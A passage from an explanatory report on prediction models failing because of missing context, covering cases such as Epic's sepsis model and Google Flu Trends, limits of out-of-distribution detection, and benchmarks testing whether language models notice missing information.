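To test whether the pneumonia network used these clues, the researchers built new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut clearly raised the score at familiar hospitals. It probably also made the network worse elsewhere, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error for the two Indiana scores overlap.

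The gap arose because signs of which hospital an image came from predicted pneumonia in the training data but not in Indiana. The evidence for this is unusually strong, because the gap appeared and disappeared as the researchers changed the pneumonia rates. They are less sure why the real rates differed so much. One possible reason is that most of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. But the program that labeled its images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even if a report mentioned it only as a possibility, so some of the difference may come from the labels.

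A drop like this can also happen within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a network for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays that scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose collection continued for another 11 months.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to over half of American hospitals, released a sepsis prediction model. It was based on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It scored each patient every 15 minutes, and a high score could set off an alert.

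*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

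The model had learned to predict a different outcome from the one the researchers tested. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a rise in the score could mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The score would then be accurate but of no use to that doctor. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after the clinician had acted.

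Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh himself didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its timing. In this report's terms, this is a changed relation, because the same readings had one label in Epic's records and could have another in Michigan's.

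The definition can't be the whole explanation. When researchers later applied a single definition at four health systems, the same model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so in one of them it did as well as Epic had claimed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for earlier outside tests. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to pick out among people who are already very sick. That could be a coverage gap, if the three original health systems had few such patients, or missing context, if the recorded measurements can't separate sepsis from the other illnesses. Nobody has retrained the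 model with just one of these factors changed, so it isn't known how much each contributes.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a replacement for its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, starting when each system switched it on. The old model kept running silently, so they could compare the two directly.

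The new model had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported. It outperformed the old model on every measure at every site. The researchers also tested it by counting only predictions made before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, a comparison that had revealed the first version's weakness. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. A deployed model can therefore perform about as well in new places as its developer claims, at least after local adjustment. All four sites had adjusted the model, so the study can't show how well it would have performed without adjustment.

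| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The right threshold still depends heavily on the site. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer.

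The last row matters too. In the first hour of a visit, the model's scores are unreliable for patients without a blood count, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard those scores. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis during that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

The study's labels have a gap like the one in the sepsis table. A case counted only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated was recorded as not having it. Alerts might also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, creating cases that agree with the alert. Sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

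As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using search queries to estimate how many Americans had flu. Searches were available at once, whereas the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived one to two weeks late, according to *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*. Google compared 50 million common queries with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that matched best. *Social media*, an article on tracking outbreaks, says the system was at first reported to be 97% accurate.

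According to Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) in *The Parable of Google Flu*, Google had only 1,152 data points against which to test 50 million queries, so many would fit by chance. Its engineers removed some obvious ones by hand, such as searches about high-school basketball, which is played in winter. But the system had still partly learned to detect winter, and in 2009 it completely missed a swine flu pandemic that broke out outside the usual flu season. This was probably a coverage gap, since the pandemic was unlike the ordinary flu seasons the system had learned from.

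Google revised the system that year. From August 2011, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and early in 2013 its estimate of doctor visits was more than double the CDC's. A common explanation was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubt this was the main cause, because the system had coped with earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu, and the overestimates lasted more than two years.

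They suspect that changes to Google's search engine caused the errors. In June 2011 Google said it had started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever". Either change could make people search for flu more often without more of them being ill. Searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors. If they are right, the design of the search page, which the data left out, changed the relation between searches and illness.

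The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 queries, so Lazer and colleagues had to use a public tool that finds searches correlated with a given series of numbers. If they are right, the missing fact was much easier to obtain than the official's debts in Lysford's river example, because Google's own engineers had made the changes.

The errors were also predictable, since an overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next. As with Widmer and Kubat's hidden contexts, a learner could have corrected for the change without knowing what it was. Lazer and colleagues showed this by combining Google's estimates with the CDC's older figures and Google's own recent errors. Google's estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a projection from the CDC's older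 figures and the time of year, and 0.23 for the combination. The search data therefore contained useful information about flu, but Google's estimates alone were less accurate than the projection made without them. Google stopped publishing the estimates in August 2015.

### Which failures get reported

These cases show that models do fail outside the data they were trained on, and they suggest plausible causes. They don't show how often models fail, and counting them would exaggerate the rate, because they became known by failing. A paper on a hospital model that works as promised attracts less attention than one on a model that misses two thirds of the patients it should detect, and researchers have more reason to examine a model they suspect is failing.

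Other failures never come to light. Google's errors were easy to see because the CDC published the correct figures every week. A hospital has to work out for itself which patients had sepsis, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. The developer may also not publish the model, which makes it harder for outsiders to check. Nobody knows whether most unreported deployments succeed or fail.

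Studies that choose their sites before seeing the results are less affected. Wong and colleagues reported the results from all four health systems, good and bad. But most of these were university hospitals with researchers on staff, and hospitals that can't afford them may adjust and monitor the model less well. A fair estimate of the failure rate would need results from a random sample of the places that use models, including those where nobody has complained.

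### A contest to predict how children would fare

Another way to avoid selective reporting is to fix the task in advance and publish the results whatever they are. The Fragile Families Challenge did this to study a sociological question, how well anyone can predict the course of a life. The data came from a study of 4,242 families with children born in large American cities around 2000. From the children's birth to age nine, researchers had interviewed parents, children and teachers, and tested the children, which produced 12,942 variables.

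Teams of scientists used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered hardship or been evicted, and whether a parent had been laid off or had enrolled in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families. The organisers held back the outcomes for other families for the final scoring.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports how well 160 teams predicted six life outcomes. The score was R², where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship, 0.19 for grades, and close to 0 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only about 10% smaller than from guessing the average. A simple regression on a few variables chosen by an expert did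 almost as well.

R² can be low for rare events even when most predictions are correct. Only 6% of the families had been evicted, so always predicting "no eviction" is right 94% of the time but still scores about 0. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that such scores are hard to compare between outcomes with different frequencies. This problem doesn't apply to grades, where an R² of 0.19 is low for such a rich dataset.

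The teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, whatever technique they used. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said in an announcement from Princeton University (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables.

The Challenge involved no distribution shift, because the held-out families belonged to the same study as the others. The held-out test showed that the predictions were poor. The Challenge therefore supports the weak version of the argument, that what a record leaves out can make predictions much less accurate, but not the moderate version, in which the failure is not visible in the data.

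### Asking the families

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out what the variables had missed. They held 114 interviews with 73 people. They chose many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning model had predicted, and some whose grades it had got right. The lead interviewers didn't know the children's grades or the predictions.

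They divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

The first part is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people whose records are identical. The second is learning error, the distance between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose that half the children with a certain record have a grade average of 2.5 and half have 3.5, and that the model predicts 2.8 for all of them. Each child is 0.5 from the true average of 3.0, so the irreducible error is 0.5² = 0.25. The prediction is 0.2 from that average, so the learning error is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.29. A better model could remove only the learning error.

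"Irreducible" error here means error that is irreducible with these features. A new column could lower it, as the depot column did for the parcels. Lundberg and colleagues found three sources of irreducible error.

Some events that affected the children's schooling happened after the records stopped at age nine, so no survey at that age could have recorded them. A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles usually attended his online school from the dining room, where his parents could see him, but in the term whose grades the model was predicting, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His average that term was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother stopped him from working in the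 basement.

Other facts were already there to be recorded before the prediction was made, but nobody had asked about them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities while Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school every morning, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04.

The third source of error was survey questions that were too coarse. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey averaged 1.25, less than half the predicted 2.71.

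All three are examples of missing context, and each story is convincing on its own. But anyone can find a reason for an outcome that has already happened. It helps a little that the interviewer didn't know the grades, though the families knew how things had turned out. Some children lose a parent and still do well at school, and we can't work out from interviews with 40 families how much a model's predictions would improve if its data included every death or helpful neighbour. The missing facts were mostly different in each family, and Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. That is perhaps their most informative result, since it counts against the hope that social scientists had overlooked one or two big causes.

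Learning error has another source, which is having too few children for so many variables. Even if all 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be far more possible records than people who have ever lived, so hardly any two children would have the same record. Cutting the list to 1,000 variables and allowing only pairs of them to interact would still leave 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 children. Adding families would reduce only learning error, while adding questions would reduce irreducible error but, as with the depot column, could increase learning error. Collecting more data can therefore make predictions worse if it adds questions without enough new families.

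Lundberg and colleagues expect other life outcomes to be about as hard to predict from surveys of this type, and one recent result is consistent with that. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) tried to predict individual lifespans from basic social and demographic facts. The best model had an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years.

They allow for exceptions where an early version of the outcome already appears in the records. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) may describe one. It applied language models to essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and found that the essays predicted cognitive ability and education as well as or better than genetic data or expert assessments. An essay directly shows how well somebody can write and reason, which a survey with four possible answers per question largely misses, but it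 would not have shown that Bella's father was going to die.

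## Whether a system can tell that something is missing

The model that predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles gave no sign that his term might be unusual. If a system could detect the cases where its data is inadequate, it could pass them to a person or ask for more information, and the gaps would do less harm. Some of these cases are unlike anything in the training data, such as a child at a hospital whose model was trained only on adults. Others look ordinary but lack a fact that the answer depends on, as Charles's record did. Detecting each kind is a separate problem, and a good solution to one may not help at all with the other.

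### Insects that belong to no known class

*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a system for checking the health of streams. The mix of insect species in a stream shows which pollutants have been in the water, so biologists net and photograph the insects, and a classifier identifies each one. Entomologists collected 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds, and the classifier identified about 90% of insects correctly. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a net also brings up leaves and rubbish. The classifier would assign everything in the net to one of its 54 kinds.

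Open-set recognition is the task of sorting items into known categories while rejecting anything that belongs to none of them. In 2011, a simple estimate put the insect classifier's equal error rate at 20%, meaning that with the two error rates set equal, it would reject a fifth of the known insects and accept a fifth of the new ones. In a sample of 900 known insects and 100 new ones, it would reject 180 known and 80 new, so most of the rejected insects would be ones it should have identified. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until someone solved this problem.

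### Scores and thresholds

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how familiar each input seems and flags inputs that score below a threshold. Many detectors take the score from a classifier already trained for another purpose.

One common score is the classifier's highest class probability. Suppose a network for cats and dogs gives one picture raw scores of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The softmax function usually used for this converts them into probabilities of 95% and 5%. A second picture, with raw scores of 1.2 and 1.0, gets 55% and 45%. With a threshold of 70%, the detector accepts the first picture and flags the second.

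Another approach uses the network's features, the list of numbers z that it computes just before the raw scores. The detector measures how far z is from the average μₖ of each known class k, and takes the nearest:

s(x) = −minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in directions where familiar pictures also vary a lot. The matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary.

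Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure how many unfamiliar ones also pass. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, they use the AUROC, which here is the probability that a familiar input scores higher than an unfamiliar one. In a 2020 experiment that Dietterich reports, researchers trained a network on 80 classes of small pictures and tested detectors on 20 others. Two distance-based methods had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.44, no better than chance. The best AUROC, 0.72, came from a detector that used the network's highest raw output without converting it into a probability.

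Dietterich proposes that networks learn features that respond to parts of known objects. A new kind of object activates fewer of these features, so its raw scores tend to be low. To test this, he and Alex Guyer blurred the object in each picture and recorded which features changed. Most of the highest raw score came from features that the object had activated and that favoured the predicted class. The detector therefore responds to a lack of familiar parts, not to the presence of strange ones. It would not flag an elephant with wings as new, but it might flag an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree.

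### A different question from the one asked

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that small improvements to these scores won't fix the underlying problem. The user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A probability-based detector instead measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and a feature-based detector measures whether the input's features are unusual. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence, because it never had to learn features that separate animals from aeroplanes.

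In one experiment, a network was trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and the Mahalanobis distance was then used to detect dogs, which were not in the training data. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

A network can be unsure about familiar pictures and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, such as a desk with a laptop on it, so a network is reasonably unsure which label to give even though the picture is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared such pictures with pictures of new classes, probability-based detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures as familiar, the detectors also accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks.

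Their evidence from language is less convincing. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another flagged fewer than 5% of the examples from a similar dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have classified many of those examples correctly, in which case flagging them would have served no purpose.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- **Training on examples of unfamiliar pictures.** Developers can teach a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers. This improved the detection of most kinds of new class, but it reduced the network's accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of classes it already knew.
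- **Adding an "other" class.** A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Measuring epistemic uncertainty.** Several networks trained on the same data may disagree about an unfamiliar input. But such disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In a test with three classes, a detector of this type got worse as its training set grew.
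- **Using larger models.** The features of a very large network trained on internet pictures still left an error of over 5% on a hard test, even for a classifier that the researchers had trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

Li and colleagues call that last error irreducible. This is a little strong, because they used only a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might have separated more of the pictures. Scale helped, but slowly. Dietterich likewise expects models trained on very broad data to have the features needed to represent new objects, such as a one-wheeled electric board that a self-driving car has never encountered.

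A natural alternative is to model the familiar data directly and flag whatever is improbable. Suppose familiar readings centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings gives −2 and 2 the same score, because they are equally rare. Yet a reading of 2 is about seven times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar one. What matters is the ratio

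p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and familiar data supply only the bottom half of it. The top half has to come from some assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues made this limit precise. Their learner trains only on known classes, then is tested on a mixture in which an unknown share α of the cases are new. It must label the known cases correctly and reject the new ones. Detection counts as learnable if there is one method whose expected error converges to the best possible error for every mixture under consideration as the training data grow.

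They found a condition that must hold for this to work. Let R_in(h) be the error of a rule h on known cases and R_out(h) its error on new ones. For every α, the lowest possible error on the mixture must satisfy

min [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

In other words, some rule must be about as good as possible on known and new cases at once. (The exact version uses the infimum, which allows for a minimum that rules approach without reaching.)

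Overlap between known and new cases breaks this condition. Suppose a known stonefly species and a new one look identical in photographs. Accepting every photograph is always right for the known species and always wrong for the new one, while rejecting every photograph does the reverse. The right side of the equation is therefore zero. The left side is the smaller of α and 1 − α, which is 10% if a tenth of the photographs show the new species. Whether accepting or rejecting is better also depends on α, and photographs of known insects contain no information about α.

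Detection can be impossible even if known and new cases never look alike. Fang and colleagues prove that fully connected networks, a basic design, can learn detection across all such problems only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but it is so large that this helps little in practice. The results are better for narrower problems, such as those where new images clearly differ from known ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect a single method to work everywhere. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so the limits don't come merely from having to choose one.

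These theorems set a demanding standard, because one guarantee must cover every problem in a large family. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which roughly lets the amount of data needed vary by problem. A developer can therefore hope for a detector that works on a particular stream or road, but must test it there.

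### Detectors in a safety case

Engineers of self-driving cars and other autonomous systems begin by writing down the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as types of road and maximum rainfall. These conditions are called the operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* illustrates three kinds of gap with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn another European sign because of its training settings, even though the data were adequate. An alarm can therefore mean that the car has left its design domain, as with the Chinese sign, or that the model doesn't cover all of that domain, as with the two European signs.

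The same review recommends setting a measurable target for the OOD detector, a maximum rate of false alarms at a stated rate of correct detections, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. If a car's camera takes ten images a second and the detector flags 5% of ordinary ones, it will raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers must also decide what follows an alarm, such as a safe stop or a call for human help, and design the whole system to allow for that response.

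Engineers can build the detector into the model or run it as a separate program. A built-in detector is faster, but its performance depends on the model it is supposed to check. A separate one is more independent but needs its own development and testing. Either way, according to the review, engineers have to keep the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, up to date while the system is in use. Mislabelled training data can also undermine the detector. When researchers trained 20 detection methods with unreliable labels, overall performance clearly fell, and many of the methods couldn't separate new objects from familiar ones that the classifier had misclassified.

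For many purposes, flagging an unfamiliar input is the wrong response. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a model to work on images from another hospital's scanner, and designers deliberately make networks ignore such differences. A perfect detector would have flagged every Swiss patient given to the American sepsis model, even though the model still did much better than chance at ranking them.

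### Changes that leave the inputs as they were

Detectors of this kind cannot catch some omissions because the input looks familiar. Dietterich gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way of an oncoming self-driving car. Every entry in the car's log is normal because the car stayed the required two metres from the pedestrian at all times, but the log doesn't show what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

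A detector's score s(x) depends only on the recorded features. If a change affects an unrecorded variable Z but leaves P(X) unchanged, the scores have the same distribution as before and the detector raises alarms at the same rate, whatever the formula for s or the amount of training data. The parcel company's second depot was such a change, and every parcel would have received the same score as before. The safety review defines concept shift as a change that leaves P(X) unchanged, so a detector that receives only X can't detect any of it.

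In practice, a change in Z often leaves some trace in X. If the second depot served different towns and the company recorded addresses, the mix of addresses would shift. A detector could flag that shift, but not whether it mattered. Outcomes would give much stronger evidence, since about 10 of the first 20 parcels after the change would arrive on time, instead of about 17. But outcomes are known only after the predictions are made, which may be too late to help a sepsis patient or a schoolchild.

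A person could instead remember that parcels go through depots and ask which depot a parcel went through. This requires knowing what the answer might depend on, and a classifier with fixed columns cannot store that knowledge. Language models were trained on text about depots, illnesses and bribery, so they could in principle detect that a question leaves out something important. Several groups have tested whether they do.

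### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is short for these models.

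The researchers scored the answers by F1, which falls both when a model misses deleted lines and when it lists lines that are still there. If 16 lines are missing and a model lists 10, of which 8 are right, its F1 is about 62%.

| | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
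| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |

Models spotted additions far more easily than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. They suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares each piece of text with the others, because a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy for it to pick out. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when they marked each place where a line was missing, which supports this explanation. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because they had to stop and restart more often instead of copying out a long missing passage.

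*AbsenceBench* is easier in one way than noticing missing context, because the models had the complete original and knew that lines might be missing. An ordinary file-comparison program would solve the task almost perfectly, and a current model that can run programs could use one. The table also shows uneven progress even among models from 2024 and early 2025. The best score on numbers was twice GPT-4o's, while the best score on code was only slightly different from GPT-4o's.

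### Asking for the one missing fact

In ordinary work, a model usually has no complete copy to compare against. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could identify what information they needed. Each problem lacked exactly one necessary fact, and the model had to choose the question that would obtain it. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many she has left. The right question is how many eggs she had at the start. Asking how many she ate would not help, because the problem already gives that number.

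The benchmark distinguishes missing facts from ambiguous wording. An ambiguous request can be answered under any of its readings, but Janet's problem has only one clear reading and lacks a fact needed to answer it.

The models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly over 80% of the time in school mathematics. They were right less than half the time on logic puzzles and on plans for stacking blocks when part of the starting arrangement was hidden. Some of the gap comes from the number of options, which averaged three or four in mathematics, 38 in logic and 46 in planning. Scores of 40% to 50% on the harder problems are therefore far better than guessing.

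Li, Kim and Wang also found that models often failed to choose the right question for problems they could solve when given every fact, so being able to use a fact apparently doesn't guarantee recognising that it is missing. On the planning problems, models tended not to answer "not sure" even when the instructions offered that option.

The list of options makes these problems easier than real ones. A model that had to explain why the fish in Lysford's river were behaving oddly would not be given a list that included Dale's debts. These models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't measure current systems.

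### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People rarely state everything they want in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving math problems, cut them into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the complete instruction at once.

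To check whether rewording had caused some of the loss, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces in a single message. The models then performed about 95% as well as they had with the original instruction, so the loss came mainly from receiving the information gradually. When they received it that way, they often attempted a full answer early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on those assumptions after later messages contradicted them. Their best attempts were only slightly worse than with the original instruction, but their results varied much more from one conversation to the next.

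The model had every fact it needed by the end of each conversation, so this isn't strictly a case of missing context. It failed because it treated the early messages as complete. A user can partly avoid this by starting a new conversation and putting everything into one message, but only after realising that the first conversation has gone wrong.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

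Andrew Bean and colleagues tested the same weakness in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, reported in 2025. They gave participants medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios directly. Participants who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group.

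This gap has at least two causes. The first is that participants often left out important details. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't mention where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. The participant had the full description, so the model could have obtained these details by asking. The second cause is that participants overlooked relevant suggestions or preferred other ones. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, roughly twice as often as participants gave one in their answers. In those cases the model already had enough information, so better questions would not by themselves fix the problem.

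Neither cause explains all the errors about what care to seek. Even with the full scenario, the models recommended the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while the people using them chose it less than 44.2% of the time.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Simulated users are evidently better at describing a problem or following advice, so the losses in Laban and colleagues' simulated conversations may understate the losses with real users. All three models in the health study date from 2024, and only a new trial with human participants could show how much better current models would do.

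### Newer models and missing premises

More recent tests show that the problem persists, although they examine narrower skills. In *Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning*, Mo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed common-knowledge premises from logic problems. In one example, a researcher boils water at 5,000 metres. The stated premises are that air pressure falls with altitude and that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and the question is whether the water can reach 100 °C. The missing premise is that lower pressure lowers the boiling point.

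They built test sets in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the problems lacked premises. They also tried their own method, OpenIKLR, which translates the problem into formal logic and runs a program that looks for a proof. If the proof fails, a language model proposes the fewest extra premises that would complete it. The program then checks the logic again, and the language model checks whether the new premises are true. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on the harder of their two benchmarks.

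| Problems with premises removed | GPT-5, step-by-step reasoning | GPT-5 with OpenIKLR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.1% | 72.4% |
| 70% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| 90% | 52.8% | 67.0% |

If the problems are otherwise similar, these figures imply that GPT-5 reasoning alone solved about 80% of the complete problems and 50% of the incomplete ones. On the easier benchmark, it solved 80.3% even when 90% of the problems lacked premises. A method that relied on the proof program and used only the stated premises solved just 15.0% of the harder set, which illustrates how badly a closed-world approach can do when people leave obvious things unsaid.

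The improvement with OpenIKLR suggests that GPT-5 often had the missing knowledge and didn't use it. When the prompt didn't ask for as few premises as possible, the model added about nine per problem instead of fewer than two, and its accuracy was six points lower. Every missing premise was general knowledge the model could be expected to have, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5 would detect a gap that such knowledge can't fill, where the right response is to ask for the missing information or decline to answer.

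*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests still newer models on reasoning about facts that stay unknown. Its 600 problems describe small worlds of 9 to 12 objects and a general rule that some objects break. The model has to write a second rule that picks out the exceptions. In the strictest version, the problem marks some facts as unknown, and the exception rule must work whatever those facts turn out to be. A model could always succeed by calling every object an exception, just as a detector could catch every unfamiliar input by flagging everything, so Batzoglou also counts unnecessary exceptions.

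Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 were among the models that most often wrote valid rules. GPT-5.4 made fewer unnecessary exceptions, but its rules were very long and less often valid. So early-2026 models could often allow for facts they had been told were unknown, but in the strictest version, rules that worked on the worlds in the prompt often failed on new worlds of the same kind.

GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that the newest models are much better at looking for information when it is clearly missing. Those games and Batzoglou's problems both make the gap obvious from the start, but Charles's record contained no hint that anything was missing.

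## Supplying context and learning after training

If a model seems to lack a fact, a developer can add it to the prompt and leave the model's weights (the numbers set in training) unchanged, or let the model keep learning from the cases it handles in use. Adding to the prompt is much more common. As *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) notes, AI agents typically stop learning before deployment.

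### Adding facts to the prompt

If a document is short enough, the user can paste it into the prompt. Retrieval automates this for larger collections. A program cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and copies them into the prompt. With tool use, the model writes a command, such as a web search or a database query. Another program runs the command and adds the result to the prompt.

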